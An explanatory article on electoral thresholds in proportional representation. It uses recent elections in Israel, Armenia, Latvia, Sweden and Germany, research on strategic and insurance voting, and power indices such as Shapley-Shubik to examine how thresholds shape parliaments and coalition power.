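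Junts pel Sí had 62 seats and could reach a majority with any one of the other five groups, and those five could win without it only if they all voted together. The Shapley-Shubik index therefore gives the CUP, with ten seats, the same 1/15 as Ciutadans, with 25. In practice the CUP had far more power than that, because no other party would help to install a government committed to independence. The CUP refused to support Artur Mas as president, and in January 2016 he stepped aside for Carles Puigdemont.

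### Israel 2026

Four years after Meretz and Balad fell below Israel's electoral threshold, the same threshold had almost no effect on who could govern. In the final count, lists that won no seats received 306,478 votes, or 5.4 per cent. *Over 300,000 votes ‘wasted’ in Israel's election* (Haas, 2026) gives 306,172, a figure from before the last corrections. Netanyahu's bloc won 53 seats, the parties allied with Gadi Eisenkot won 48, and the two Arab lists won 19.

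Haas points out that the excluded right-wing parties together won fewer votes than one excluded centrist list that might have joined Netanyahu's opponents, although forecasters had expected small right-wing parties to cost him several seats. The centrist list, an alliance of the Reservists and the Economic Party, won 155,199 votes in the final count, about 30,000 short of the threshold of 184,947 reported by Israel National News. On the right, Amcha Yisrael, led by the former general Ofer Winter, won 95,764 votes after Netanyahu campaigned hard against it. Noam ran alone this time and won only 9,928.

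The wasted votes came from both sides, so each bloc's bonus was roughly proportional to its size, at about 2 percentage points for each of the two larger blocs and 1 for the Arab lists. Those votes could not have given either large bloc the 61 seats needed for a majority. If seats had matched votes exactly and all the wasted votes had gone to Netanyahu's allies, his bloc would have had about 57 seats. If they had all gone to Eisenkot's allies instead, his bloc and Ra'am together would have had about 59.

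Whether or not the small parties got in, Eisenkot therefore needed either the Joint List, the larger of the Arab lists, or a party from Netanyahu's bloc. The Arab lists won a record 19 seats in total, according to The Jerusalem Post. Eisenkot told President Isaac Herzog on 6 December that he had formed a government, but he still has to win a vote of confidence in the Knesset. Globes' *Eisenkot tells President Herzog he has formed a gov't* (2026) reports that he is prepared to hold new elections if he fails.

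### Two near misses in 2026

In Armenia's election of 7 June 2026, the Prosperous Armenia party missed the threshold by even less than the BSW did in Germany. It won 58,287 votes, or 3.9893 per cent, when it needed 4 per cent, according to the final results in *Prosperous Armenia misses parliament threshold*. The published percentages imply that it was about 156 votes short. The electoral commission had annulled the results of three polling stations, which in its view made no difference to the outcome. It rejected opposition groups' demand for a new election.

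Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan's party, Civil Contract, won 49.7 per cent of the vote and 64 of the 105 seats. Strong Armenia won 29 seats and the Armenia Alliance 12. If Prosperous Armenia had entered parliament, it would have had about five seats, and Civil Contract would still have had at least 58. Ordinary laws need 53 votes, so no opposition party would have had any power over them.

Prosperous Armenia's narrow miss affects which laws Civil Contract can change alone. Armenia's constitution requires the votes of three fifths of all members, or 63, to change certain important laws, including the electoral code. Civil Contract has 64 seats. If Prosperous Armenia had entered parliament, Civil Contract would have had at most 62 seats, made up of 58 of the 101 ordinary seats and up to four reserved for national minorities. It would have needed the support of at least one other party to change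 the election rules, including the threshold.

With no threshold, Civil Contract would have been weaker still. Its share of the vote would have given it about 50 of the 101 ordinary seats, so its majority would have depended on the seats for minorities.

In Latvia, the Union of Greens and Farmers (ZZS) lost all its seats on 3 October 2026. With 98 per cent of the ballots counted, it had 4.46 per cent of the vote, below the 5 per cent threshold. In proportion to its votes, it would have won four or five of the 100 seats. Daily Baltic's *ZZS fails to enter parliament for first time* (2026) notes that the party had never before failed to enter parliament, and that its leaders included the speaker of the outgoing parliament. Its chairman, Armands Krauze, thought that the party's inconsistency on values might have reduced its support.

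The Latvian election of 2022 was a larger shock, with 29 per cent of the votes going to lists that won no seats. Harmony, which had won the most votes in 2018, fell just below the 5 per cent threshold. The effective number of parties was 10.3 in votes and 6.1 in seats. Voters had not concentrated on a few parties, so much of the reduction came from the threshold.

### Why countries are hard to compare

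Arend Lijphart's 1994 book *Electoral Systems and Party Systems* is an influential comparison of countries with high and low thresholds, covering 27 democracies from 1945 to 1990. To compare legal thresholds with the effects of constituency size, he put both on a single scale, the effective threshold. A later version of his formula estimates the threshold in a constituency of M seats as 75/(M + 1) per cent. This gives about 10 per cent for an average Spanish constituency, 6 per cent for a Polish one and 0.5 per cent for the Netherlands. If the legal threshold is higher, it replaces this figure.

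Lijphart found that the effective threshold was the best predictor of how disproportional an election would be, but was less closely related to the number of parties. In a 2011 study of 609 elections in 81 countries between 1945 and 2006, John Carey and Simon Hix found that constituencies of about six seats gave results almost as proportional as much larger ones, with fewer parties and simpler coalitions.

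These studies describe broad patterns well, but they cannot isolate the effect of a legal threshold, partly because countries choose their thresholds, often in response to what they are meant to influence. Israel has raised its threshold three times since 1990. The table groups Israel's elections by the threshold in force and gives the average of each measure. It uses Trinity College Dublin's figures up to 2022 and the final results for 2026.

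| Israel's threshold (%) | Elections | Effective parties, votes | Effective parties, seats | Gallagher index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1951–1988 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 1992–2003 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2006–2013 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| 3.25 | 2015–2026 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 2.7 |

In the first three rows, the number of parties rises with the threshold. The most plausible explanation is that the number was growing for other reasons and the Knesset raised the threshold to contain it. Israel also elected its prime minister directly between 1996 and 2001, which let people vote for a small party in parliament without giving up their say over who governed. The rise to 3.25 per cent coincided with a small fall in the number of parties, but individual elections since then range from 5.0 effective parties in 2020 to 8.5 in 2021.

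Poland's first democratic elections look more like an experiment, because the country introduced a 5 per cent threshold between the 1991 and 1993 votes. In 1991, when most seats had no national threshold, the effective number of parties in the Sejm was 10.9. In 1993 it fell to 3.9, although the effective number in votes was still 9.8. Over a third of the votes elected nobody, and two parties with 36 per cent of the vote between them, the post-communist SLD and the PSL, won 303 of the 460 seats. By 1997 the effective number in votes had also fallen, to 4.6, and the Gallagher index of disproportionality had dropped from 17.8 to 10.6. The first election under a new threshold can therefore be a bad guide to later ones. Poland's party system was also changing quickly in those years, and it would probably have become somewhat less fragmented without the rule.

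The other difficulty is that the effect of a legal threshold depends on the size of constituencies and the method of allocating seats. Sweden and Slovenia both have a 4 per cent threshold, but in 2022 Sweden's Gallagher index was 0.6 and Slovenia's was 11.5, mostly because hardly any Swedish votes were wasted and almost a quarter of Slovenian ones were. Portugal has no legal threshold, but because of its constituencies its index that year was 7.9 and the Socialists won a majority of seats with about 41 per cent of the vote. Greece's high index of 9.0 in June 2023 owed more to the extra seats it gives the largest party than to its 3 per cent threshold.

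In Croatia, the two kinds of hurdle reinforce each other. Trinity College Dublin calls the country's results anomalous because its ten constituencies have 14 seats each, and constituencies of that size normally produce fairly proportional results. But parties also need 5 per cent of the vote in a constituency to win seats there, and many small ones miss it. The D'Hondt method then favours the larger remaining parties. In 2011 one party won nine of the 14 seats in each of two constituencies with 42 per cent of the vote. In another, the two largest parties won all 14 seats with 66 per cent between them.

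When there are very few seats, the legal threshold may not matter. Cyprus had six seats in the European Parliament in 2004 and a legal threshold of 1.8 per cent. Two lists each had almost 11 per cent of the vote, but For Europe won a seat with 36,112 votes and the socialist party EDEK won none with 36,075. A comparison based on the legal threshold would rank Cyprus among the most open systems in Europe.

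How researchers count parties also affects the results. Trinity College Dublin treats Turkey's 2023 alliances as single units, which gives an effective number of 2.4 parties by seats and a Gallagher index of 3.6. Counting the seven parties separately would make the parliament appear more fragmented. This choice matters specifically in countries where a high threshold has encouraged parties to run together.

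All of these measures are calculated from votes cast, so they leave out parties that were not on the ballot. Benin introduced exceptionally high thresholds and strict conditions for candidates before its 2019 election. Only two parties took part, both supporters of the president, because the others were barred or boycotted the vote. Their seats were almost exactly proportional to their votes, and the Gallagher index was 0.4, lower than in any Dutch election since 1946.

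## How do parties and voters adapt to a threshold?

The French political scientist Maurice Duverger distinguished between the mechanical and psychological effects of electoral rules. The mechanical effect of an electoral threshold is that votes for lists below it elect nobody. The psychological effect is that parties and voters change their behaviour before the election because they expect this. Small parties merge or withdraw. Voters desert parties that seem likely to fail, or vote for a small party that their favourite needs as a coalition partner.

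Recalculating an old election with a different threshold captures only the mechanical effect, because it holds the votes fixed. But voters react even to obscure changes in the rules. In *Mechanical and psychological effects of electoral reform*, Jon Fiva and Olle Folke found clear psychological effects after Norway changed the formula its municipalities used to allocate seats.

### Joint lists in Israel

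In 2014 the Knesset raised Israel's threshold from 2 to 3.25 per cent. In the 2013 election, three lists supported mainly by Arab citizens had won 11 seats in total. Ra'am and Ta'al, running together, won 3.65 per cent of the vote, Hadash won 2.99 per cent and Balad won 2.56 per cent. With the same votes, only the Ra'am and Ta'al list would have passed the new threshold.

The four parties had little in common, since Ra'am is Islamist, Hadash is led by communists and Balad is Arab nationalist. They still formed the Joint List for the 2015 election and became the third-largest group in the Knesset. The alliance has since broken up and re-formed several times.

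| Election | Lists | Votes together (%) | Seats together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Ra'am–Ta'al; Hadash; Balad | 9.2 | 11 |
| 2015 | Joint List | 10.6 | 13 |
| April 2019 | Hadash–Ta'al; Ra'am–Balad | 7.8 | 10 |
| September 2019 | Joint List | 10.6 | 13 |
| 2020 | Joint List | 12.7 | 15 |
| 2021 | Joint List without Ra'am; Ra'am | 8.6 | 10 |
| 2022 | Hadash–Ta'al; Ra'am; Balad | 10.7 | 10 |
| 2026 | Joint List without Ra'am; Ra'am | 14.7 | 19 |

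The four parties won almost the same share of the vote in September 2019 and in 2022, but they won three fewer seats in 2022 because Balad ran alone and missed the threshold. Running together also seems to have attracted voters. Turnout among Arab citizens fell from about 64 per cent in 2015 to about 49 per cent in April 2019, when the parties ran as two lists, and recovered when they reunited.

A party may still have good reasons to leave a joint list. Ra'am ran alone in 2021 and won only four seats, but it became the first independent Arab party to join a governing coalition, which needed those seats for its majority. As part of the Joint List, it would have needed its partners' consent, or a split, to join.

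In 2022 Labor refused to form a joint list with Meretz, another party of the Zionist left. Together they won 6.85 per cent of the vote, but Meretz missed the threshold and Labor won only four seats. They merged as the Democrats in 2024 and won eight seats in 2026 with a slightly smaller share of the vote, 6.44 per cent.

Before the 2026 election, small parties were under pressure to join forces because the number of votes they needed had risen. Passing the threshold took about 155,000 votes in 2022. Ettinger (2026) reports in *No 200,000 votes?* that the Taub Center, an Israeli research institute, estimated it would take 171,000 in 2026 at 70 per cent turnout and 195,000 at 80 per cent. The number rose mainly because there were more eligible voters, almost 7.6 million compared with 6.8 million. The Reservists, led by Yoaz Hendel, and the Economic Party announced their joint list on 6 September,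 two days before the deadline.

Others withdrew in the final week of the campaign, including Benny Gantz's Blue and White and a small movement called Achi, according to Haas. Prime Minister Netanyahu tried to make Ofer Winter's Amcha Yisrael withdraw too, but Winter refused (Rubinstein, 2026, *High voter turnout leaves small parties below electoral threshold*). Winter's allies argued that his candidacy had kept Hendel's list, a possible partner for Netanyahu's opponents, out of the Knesset. Hendel would have needed nearly a third of Winter's votes to get in, and nobody knows how many he would have received.

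### Higher thresholds for joint lists

Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia all set a higher threshold for joint lists than for single parties. In Poland, joint lists need 8 per cent and single parties 5 per cent. The Czech Republic requires 8 per cent for lists of two parties and 11 per cent for lists of three or more. In the Slovak election of 2020, a joint list of two parties, Progressive Slovakia and Spolu, needed 7 per cent but won 6.96 per cent, missing the threshold by fewer than a thousand votes.

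An ordinary threshold sets the same minimum size for every player, but a higher threshold for joint lists sets a larger minimum for players formed by a merger. In Poland, a single party needs 5 per cent of the vote and a joint list needs 8 per cent, so two parties with 3 and 4 per cent cannot enter parliament together, although a single party with 7 per cent can. Two parties that are each below 5 per cent can succeed together only if both have more than 3 per cent. A joint list can also shut out a party that would have succeeded alone, such as one with 5.5 per cent that takes on a partner with 2 per cent.

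In February 2021 the Czech Constitutional Court struck down the thresholds for joint lists, which were 10 per cent for two parties, 15 for three and 20 for four or more. A single party needed 5 per cent, so two, three or four parties that each fell short of that would also fall short together. A joint list of up to four parties could therefore pass only if at least one member would have passed alone, assuming that the alliance attracted no new voters.

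Parties can avoid the higher threshold for coalitions by running under a single name. In 2019 three Polish left-wing parties put their candidates on the list of one of them, the SLD, so that 5 per cent would be enough. They won 12.6 per cent and would have passed either way, but the same approach would have got the United Left into parliament in 2015. The threshold depends on who registers the list, not on whether its members vote together afterwards, which is what matters in the theory of weighted voting.

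### When a joint list divides after the election

A list can split once its members have their seats, as Together did in 2026. If two small parties enter parliament on one list and then separate, parliament contains the small players that the threshold was meant to keep out.

Suppose five parties win 46, 40, 8, 3 and 3 per cent of the vote in a house of 100 seats with a 5 per cent threshold. The two smallest parties can run separately and miss the threshold, or form a joint list that passes it with 6 per cent.

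| What the two small parties do | Seats | Largest party's power (%) | Second and third parties' power, each (%) | Small parties' joint power (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run separately | 49, 43, 8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Run together and stay together | 46, 40, 8, 6 | 50.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Run together, then divide | 46, 40, 8, 3, 3 | 40.0 | 23.3 | 13.3 |

These are Shapley-Shubik indices with a quota of 51. The last row shows the parliament that the election would have produced without a threshold. A threshold of 8 per cent for joint lists would have kept both small parties out and produced the parliament in the first row.

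The parties in this example lose some power by splitting, but real parties often split because they disagree. The Blue and White alliance won 33 seats in Israel's March 2020 election and broke up later that month over Gantz's decision to negotiate with Netanyahu. Gantz kept 15 members, 16 went with Yair Lapid, and two, including Hendel, formed their own party. Under Israel's 3.25 per cent threshold, no party could have won only two seats in an election.

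Parliaments can discourage such splits by also setting a minimum size for parliamentary groups. In the Bundestag, members need 5 per cent of the seats to form a full group, which brings money, staff and rights in debates. When Sahra Wagenknecht and nine others quit the Left party in 2023 to found the BSW, the Left fell from 38 members to 28. It needed 37, so it lost its status as a full group. Such a rule reduces the rewards of splitting, but members who leave keep their votes and the influence that comes with them.

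### Deserting a party or rescuing it

Voters have to decide whether a party near the threshold is worth their vote. Klausen, in *The Disproportionate Power of Votes Near Electoral Thresholds*, compares the number of seats that an extra vote can be expected to add for such a party with the number it adds for a large party. This ratio, the weight of the vote, is

w = t·f(t) + p,

where t is the threshold, p is the probability that the party passes it, and f(t) is the probability density of the party's result at exactly t. The first term covers the small chance that the vote lifts the party over the threshold and so wins it all of its seats at once. The second covers the ordinary value of a vote for a party that gets in.

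In one of the last polls before the German election of 2025, which questioned about 2,000 people, the FDP and the BSW each stood at 5 per cent. If the poll's only error was random sampling error, a vote for either party was worth 4.6 votes for a large one. A vote for the Left, at 7.5 per cent, was worth almost exactly 1, and a vote for a party at 4 per cent would have been worth about 0.35. A small drop in the polls can therefore turn a vote worth several votes for a large party into one that is probably wasted.

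Real polls have errors larger than sampling error alone. If the standard deviation is one percentage point, about twice the sampling error, the weight falls to 2.5 for a party at 5 per cent and rises to 1.4 for one at 4 per cent. The FDP and the BSW both fell short of the threshold, so votes for them elected nobody. The formula also measures seats rather than majorities, so a voter who wants a particular coalition may do better to vote for a larger party.

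The calculation helps to explain why small parties dislike bad polls. The last polls before Israel's 2026 election placed Amcha Yisrael around the threshold, but it won only about half the votes it needed. Hendel, whose list also fell short, took responsibility but complained that the media "kept drumming into people's heads" that it would fail, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Reservists-Economic Party just below threshold as double-envelopes uncounted* (2026). It is hard to prove that voters left a party because they expected it to fail, since they may have had other reasons. Netanyahu's campaign against Winter, for example, was about more than the threshold.

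Voters can also lend their vote to a small party so that it clears the threshold and can partner with their favourite. Political scientists call this threshold insurance voting. In *Threshold Insurance Voting in PR Systems* (2014), Annika Fredén sets three conditions for it: the voter considers which government might result, votes for a party at risk of missing the threshold, and prefers another party.

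Sweden has a threshold of 4 per cent and usually two competing blocs of parties, which suits this kind of voting. In 2010 the Christian Democrats were the weakest of the four governing parties. Fredén (2015) reports in *Evidence from Sweden shows the importance of parties signalling potential coalition partners* that most of their voters gave the highest score to the Moderates, the prime minister's party. In 2014 the Christian Democrats cleared the threshold again, while the Feminist Initiative on the left fell short. The Social Democrats had given no clear sign that they would govern with it.

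Experiments suggest that such signals matter. In *Opinion Polls, Coalition Signals and Strategic Voting*, Fredén showed survey participants randomly chosen polls and coalition announcements. Their willingness to cast an insurance vote depended on whether the polls put the small party above or below the threshold and whether it belonged to a coalition. However, *Insurance strategic considerations in coalition-oriented systems*, by Fredén and Sohlberg, used a 2014 panel survey and found that voters often considered an insurance vote early in the campaign but did not cast one.

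The Swedish election of September 2026 was probably the clearest case yet of voters adapting to a threshold. Most forecasts had the Liberals, a governing party, below the 4 per cent threshold, but they had 5.4 per cent with 94 per cent of the districts counted. IEP Berlin's *Wahlmonitor* (2026) cites an exit poll in which about 42 per cent of Liberal voters had chosen the Moderates in 2022 and only 30 per cent had chosen the Liberals. Without the former Moderate voters, the Liberals would have had about 3.1 per cent and no seats.

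At that stage of the count, the government and the Sweden Democrats, who supported it, had 173 of the 349 seats. If the former Moderate voters had stayed with their party, the government and the Sweden Democrats would have had about 168. Some of these voters may have come to prefer the Liberals, so the exit poll gives only an upper limit on how many lent their votes.

In Germany the FDP has often depended on votes from CDU/CSU supporters. Before the state election in Lower Saxony in January 2013, polls put it around the 5 per cent threshold, but it won 9.9 per cent. The polling institute Forschungsgruppe Wahlen found that about 80 per cent of FDP voters liked the CDU best. The FDP won far more votes than it needed to enter parliament, and the CDU and FDP still lost to the Social Democrats and the Greens by one seat.

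In the federal election that September, the CDU asked its supporters not to lend their votes to the FDP. The FDP won 4.8 per cent and missed the threshold by about 103,000 votes, while the Union had over 18 million. The Union fell five seats short of a majority. It could form a majority with any one of the other three parties, and they could outvote it only if all three combined, so it had half of the Shapley-Shubik power. If it had lent the FDP enough votes to pass the threshold, it could have formed a majority with any one of four parties, including the FDP, and its share of the power would have risen to 60 per cent.

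### Voting for power

In *Proportional Representation and Strategic Voters*, Slinko and White (2007) study when a voter gains by voting for a party other than their favourite. They distinguish voters who care about each party's number of seats from voters who care about each party's power. Their model ignores rounding, so parties can have fractions of seats.

Without a threshold, voters who care about seats should always vote for their favourite party, but with one they can sometimes do better by voting for another. Suppose there are 100 voters, the threshold is 5 per cent, and parties A, B and C would get 48, 4 and 48 votes if everyone voted sincerely. One of A's voters values a parliament consisting only of A at 10, only of B at 8 and only of C at 0. Under sincere voting, A and C have half the seats each, which this voter values at 5. If the voter switches to B, B enters parliament with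 5 per cent of the seats and the value rises to 4.7 + 0.4 = 5.1.

Voters who care about power can have a reason to vote tactically even without a threshold, depending on their attitude to uncertainty. Suppose A, B and C have 11, 50 and 40 votes. Any two of them together have a majority, so each has a third of the power. If one of A's supporters votes for B instead, B has a majority and all of the power. This is better for a supporter who likes B almost as much as A, but not for one who thinks B is barely better than C. Two people who rank the parties in the same order could therefore vote tactically against each other.

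With a threshold, voters who rank the parties the same way can all agree that a tactical vote improves the result. If A, B and C have 47, 4 and 49 votes and the threshold is 5 per cent, B wins no seats and C has a majority. If one of A's supporters switches to B, all three parties win seats and each has a third of the power. Every voter who ranks A first and C last prefers this, however much or little they like B.

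Tactical voters also need to know how many others will join them. In another of Slinko and White's examples, the threshold is 6 per cent and A, B and C would have 6, 46 and 48 votes. Some of A's supporters would rather see B govern alone than have no majority. If three of them switch to B, A drops out and B has a majority with 49 of the remaining 97 votes. If only one switches, A still drops out, but C has the majority with 48 of 95.

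Slinko and White apply the model to New Zealand's 2005 election. The Greens won 5.3 per cent, just above the 5 per cent threshold, after the last two polls had put them at 5.1 and 4.6. Slinko and White had heard of Labour supporters who voted for the Greens to help the party into parliament. They calculated what would have happened if 0.4 per cent of the voters had chosen Labour instead of the Greens.

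| Party | Actual seats | Shapley-Shubik index (%) | Seats without the Greens | Shapley-Shubik index (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 50 | 32.4 | 54 | 41.4 |
| National | 48 | 26.2 | 50 | 21.4 |
| NZ First | 7 | 14.3 | 7 | 21.4 |
| Greens | 6 | 11.0 | – | – |
| Four others | 10 | 16.2 | 10 | 15.7 |

When the Greens entered parliament, Labour lost 9 percentage points of power and the Greens gained 11. Helping the Greens was therefore worthwhile only for Labour supporters who valued the Greens' power at least 83 per cent as much as Labour's. Even for those supporters the gain was small, and Labour governed with NZ First and two smaller parties instead of the Greens. About 29 per cent of voters split their two votes between parties, but many did so for non-tactical reasons, such as having no local candidate from their favourite party. The case shows that a tactical vote can be rational,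 but it doesn't show how many people cast one.

### What happened when Hesse abolished its threshold

Before 2001, parties in the German state of Hesse needed 5 per cent of the vote to enter a municipal council. The state then abolished this rule for all 426 municipalities. Baskaran and Lopes da Fonseca (2013), in *Electoral thresholds and the success of minor parties*, used the fact that abolition mattered more in larger councils, which have a lower natural threshold. Without the rule, a party needed about 3.3 per cent of the vote to win a seat in a 15-seat council and about 2.2 per cent in a 23-seat council.

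State law allows larger councils above certain population levels, such as 3,000 inhabitants. As in the study of Spanish towns, places just above and just below a cutoff should otherwise be similar. Baskaran and Lopes da Fonseca compared the two groups before and after the reform, over six elections from 1989 to 2011, and treated any change in the difference between them as the effect of abolishing the threshold.

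Small parties' vote share rose by about 6 to 8 points more where the natural threshold was one percentage point lower. The losses fell mainly on the two largest parties, particularly the CDU. Turnout did not change. Small parties gained more in votes than in seats, which suggests that the effect was mostly psychological. If the reform had only let in parties that already had voters, their seat share would have risen more than their vote share.

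The size of the estimate calls for some caution. It counts all parties outside the four main national ones as small, including local voters' associations that were already strong in many councils and gained most from the reform. When Baskaran and Lopes da Fonseca analysed each population cutoff separately, none of the effects was statistically significant. The reform also gave each voter as many votes as their council had seats, to distribute among candidates as they liked. Voters electing larger councils therefore got more votes, which may also have helped local candidates.

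Established parties responded as well. Municipalities where abolishing the threshold mattered more tended to shrink their councils, which raised the natural threshold again. Baskaran and Lopes da Fonseca (2016), in *Electoral competition and endogenous political institutions*, examine this as a way for large parties to offset their new competitors' gains. The number of parties on the councils did not clearly increase.

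Electoral rules can also affect which kind of party succeeds. In Moroccan local elections, municipalities above a certain population used proportional representation and smaller ones used majority voting. Pellicer and Wegner (2013) found that parties relying on personal favours won half as many seats just above the cutoff as just below it, while the party with a clear programme won twice as many. The estimates are imprecise because few municipalities were close to the cutoff, and the study concerns the whole voting system, not a legal threshold.

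### Parties just above and just below the line

A threshold can affect a party long after the election. Seats in parliament bring money, attention and experience, and voters may consider the party a safer choice next time. In *Staying in the First League*, Dinas, Riera and Roussias (2015) compared parties that narrowly passed a national threshold with parties that narrowly missed one, in democracies around the world from 1946 to 2011. Because thresholds differ, they rescaled all results to a common threshold of 3.51 per cent.

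Getting into parliament raised a party's vote share at the next election by about 2.2 percentage points, on the rescaled figures. It also raised the proportion of later elections that a party contested by about 12 percentage points. Parties that missed out were more likely to dissolve or merge. The real vote advantage may be larger, because the vote comparison includes only parties that ran again, and the weakest losers often did not.

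This evidence is good but not conclusive. When the sample includes only the parties closest to the threshold, the estimate falls to 1.9 points and is no longer statistically significant. Parties that narrowly got in had also won about 3 points less at the previous election than those that narrowly missed. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a difference between rising and declining parties.

*Bottom-up spillover effect for radical right parties* applies the same method to regional elections between 1965 and 2019. A radical right party that passed the threshold for a regional parliament did substantially better in the next federal election. The paper suggests that entering a parliament makes such a party more acceptable to voters who had been embarrassed to support it. The study did not establish a similar effect for other kinds of party.

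### Do these reactions change who has power?

When parties and voters adapt, fewer votes are wasted, so the threshold less often turns a minority of votes into a majority of seats. In Israel, the share of all votes needed for a majority of seats rose from about 45.6 per cent in 2022 to 47.3 per cent in 2026. But adaptation also tends to leave fewer separate parties, which can affect power as much as excluding parties does.

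The result depends on where the votes go. When a threshold excludes a party, all the others gain seats in proportion to their size, but if its voters desert it, they may move to just one of them. In the 100-seat house from the opening section, the four parties had 46, 40, 10 and 4 per cent of the vote, and the threshold was 5 per cent.

| What voters do | Seats | Largest party's power (%) |
|---|---|---|
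| Vote as before, so the smallest party fails | 48, 42, 10 | 33.3 |
| The smallest party's voters all choose the largest | 50, 40, 10 | 66.7 |
| The smallest party's voters all choose the second | 46, 44, 10 | 33.3 |
| The largest party lends the smallest 1 per cent | 45, 40, 10, 5 | 41.7 |

Psychological effects can reverse the mechanical one. The largest party loses power if the threshold excludes the smallest party, but gains a lot if the smallest party's voters switch to it before the election. The largest party also has more power if it lends the smallest party enough votes to pass the threshold than if it lets that party fail, even though it wins three fewer seats by lending.

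The power index probably overstates the independence of a party that needs votes from a larger partner's supporters to pass the threshold. The larger party can ask those supporters to return at the next election, as the CDU did in 2013, when the FDP lost all its seats in the Bundestag for the first time.

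## Which threshold represents voters best, and can excluded votes be saved?

Raising the threshold leaves more voters without a representative but lets fewer parties into parliament. *The Number of Parties and Decision-Making in Legislatures* (Bannikova, Jelnov and Jelnov, 2021) uses a mathematical model to look for the threshold that best balances these effects. The answer depends on how the paper defines good representation. Letting voters name a second choice may save most of the excluded votes without removing the threshold.

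### A lobbyist who buys the cheapest majority

In the model, parliament decides on a bill by simple majority, and each party votes as a bloc. Each party's position is a random number between −1 and 1. Parties above 0 oppose the bill, and the others support it. A party at 0.3 will change sides for a payment of 0.3, so a strongly opposed party costs more than a nearly indifferent one. A lobbyist who wants the bill to pass looks for the cheapest way to reach a majority.

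If there are two parties, one of them has a majority. Half the time it supports the bill and the lobbyist pays nothing. Otherwise its price averages 0.5, so the lobbyist pays 0.25 on average overall.

With three parties of random size, one party still has a majority in three quarters of cases, and the average cost in those is again 0.25. In the other cases any two parties can pass the bill, and the lobbyist's cost depends on how many oppose it:

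| Parties opposed | Probability | Parties to buy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 1/2 | none | 0 |
| Two | 3/8 | the cheaper one | 1/3 |
| Three | 1/8 | the two cheapest | 3/4 |

The average for these cases is 0.219, which brings the overall average down to 0.242. Bannikova and colleagues then simulated larger parliaments a million times and found that the cost keeps falling as the number of parties rises, because some parties are then more likely to be nearly indifferent. If all parties are the same size, we can calculate the cost exactly. It is 0.203 with five parties and approaches 0.125 as their number grows.

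The full model adds an election. A random number of parties compete, each wins a random number of votes, and those above the threshold share 100 seats by the D'Hondt method. Voters share their party's position. The lobbyist also has a random position, for or against the bill, and will spend less than that position's distance from 0. If a majority costs more than that, the lobbyist pays nothing and the parties vote as they like. Bannikova and colleagues define fairness as the probability that parliament makes the decision most voters want.

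A higher threshold makes parliament more expensive to buy, but it also excludes more voters' opinions. In 100,000 simulated elections, fairness was close to its best for thresholds between 1 and 5 per cent and fell above 5 per cent. The result was similar when most parties were near the centre, where they were cheaper to buy but the lobbyist was less willing to pay.

### How much the simulation proves

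Most parliamentary democracies with proportional representation have thresholds in this range, and Bannikova and colleagues present theirs as the first mathematical model to justify them. However, their result is stronger evidence that low thresholds avoid harm than that they do good. Fairness hardly varies between 1 and 5 per cent, so the model gives no reason to prefer the German threshold to one close to the Dutch.

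The flat stretch probably arises because the model draws every party's votes from the same Poisson distribution, which makes the parties fairly similar in size. If ten parties average 100 votes each, a party misses a 5 per cent threshold only if it gets about 50 votes or fewer. This practically never happens, so thresholds up to 5 per cent have almost no effect. With 30 such parties, the average share is 3.3 per cent and a 5 per cent threshold excludes practically all of them. The point at which fairness starts to fall should therefore depend on the number of parties, although Bannikova and colleagues expect the result not to be sensitive to it. Real parties differ much more in size. In Germany in 2025, their shares ranged from 28.5 per cent to almost nothing.

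The model also makes it very easy to buy parliament. If all parties are the same size and the threshold excludes nobody, the lobbyist defeats a hostile majority half the time with one party and about 77 per cent of the time with very many. Fairness falls from 75 per cent to about 61 per cent as the number of parties grows. The model has only one lobbyist, and adding a rival could change this result.

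The model treats parties' positions as independent of each other and of party size. Real parties usually belong to camps, and five left-wing parties may be no harder to win over than one. The model also assumes that parties and voters do not react to the threshold, although the Hesse reform suggests that their reaction can matter more than the direct effect. It leaves out the main argument for thresholds, the stability of governments.

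The paper's evidence from real elections is weak. Across 787 elections in 37 countries between 1900 and 2020, the correlation between the number of parties and the share of wasted votes was −0.055. Bannikova and colleagues take the negative sign to mean that many parties go together with misrepresentation, but it means that elections with more parties wasted slightly fewer votes. The correlation is also practically zero. The number of parties accounts for 0.3 per cent of the variation in wasted votes, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in eight.

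### Seats, power or influence?

Laakso (1980), in *Electoral Justice as a Criterion for Different Systems of Proportional Representation*, proposed that an election is just if every party's Shapley-Shubik index, a measure of its power, equals its share of the votes. The usual standard of fairness compares a party's share of the votes with its share of the seats. To measure injustice, Laakso adds up the gaps between the parties' power and vote shares and divides by two, so that 0 is perfect and 100 per cent is the worst possible result. The same calculation with seats in place of power measures disproportionality.

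Laakso applied both measures to nine Finnish elections between 1945 and 1972, recalculating the seats with several allocation methods. The average gap between votes and seats never exceeded 6 per cent. The gap between votes and power was 16.9 per cent with the Sainte-Laguë method, which Germany now uses, and 30.0 per cent with D'Hondt if parties could not form electoral alliances. The more proportional methods also produced smaller gaps between votes and power.

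Laakso's conclusion that a perfectly proportional election is never perfectly just unless all parties have the same number of seats has exceptions. If four parties in a 120-seat house have 50, 30, 30 and 10 seats, in exact proportion to their votes, their power indices are 5/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/12, the same as their vote shares. A threshold that excluded the smallest party, with 8.3 per cent of the vote, would leave the other three with a third of the power each and raise the gap between votes and power from 0 to 16.7 per cent.

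A threshold can also make an election less proportional but more just. The table shows how a 5 per cent threshold affects two elections for a 100-seat house.

| Votes (%) | Seats with threshold | Vote–seat gap, without → with (%) | Vote–power gap, without → with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48, 48, 4 | 50, 50 | 0 → 4 | 29 → 4 |
| 49, 47, 4 | 51, 49 | 0 → 4 | 29 → 51 |

Without the threshold, each party has a third of the power in both elections. When the two large parties are level, excluding the small one gives each of them half of the power, which is close to their shares of the votes. If one vote in a hundred moves from one large party to the other, the same threshold gives the larger party a majority and all of the power. The threshold has the same effect on proportionality in both elections, but it makes the first result more just and the second less just.

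In the German election of 2025, both gaps would have been smaller with a lower threshold.

| Parties admitted | Vote–seat gap (%) | Vote–power gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As in the official result | 13.7 | 20.9 |
| Also the BSW | 8.8 | 12.2 |
| Also the BSW and the FDP (4% threshold) | 4.4 | 10.9 |

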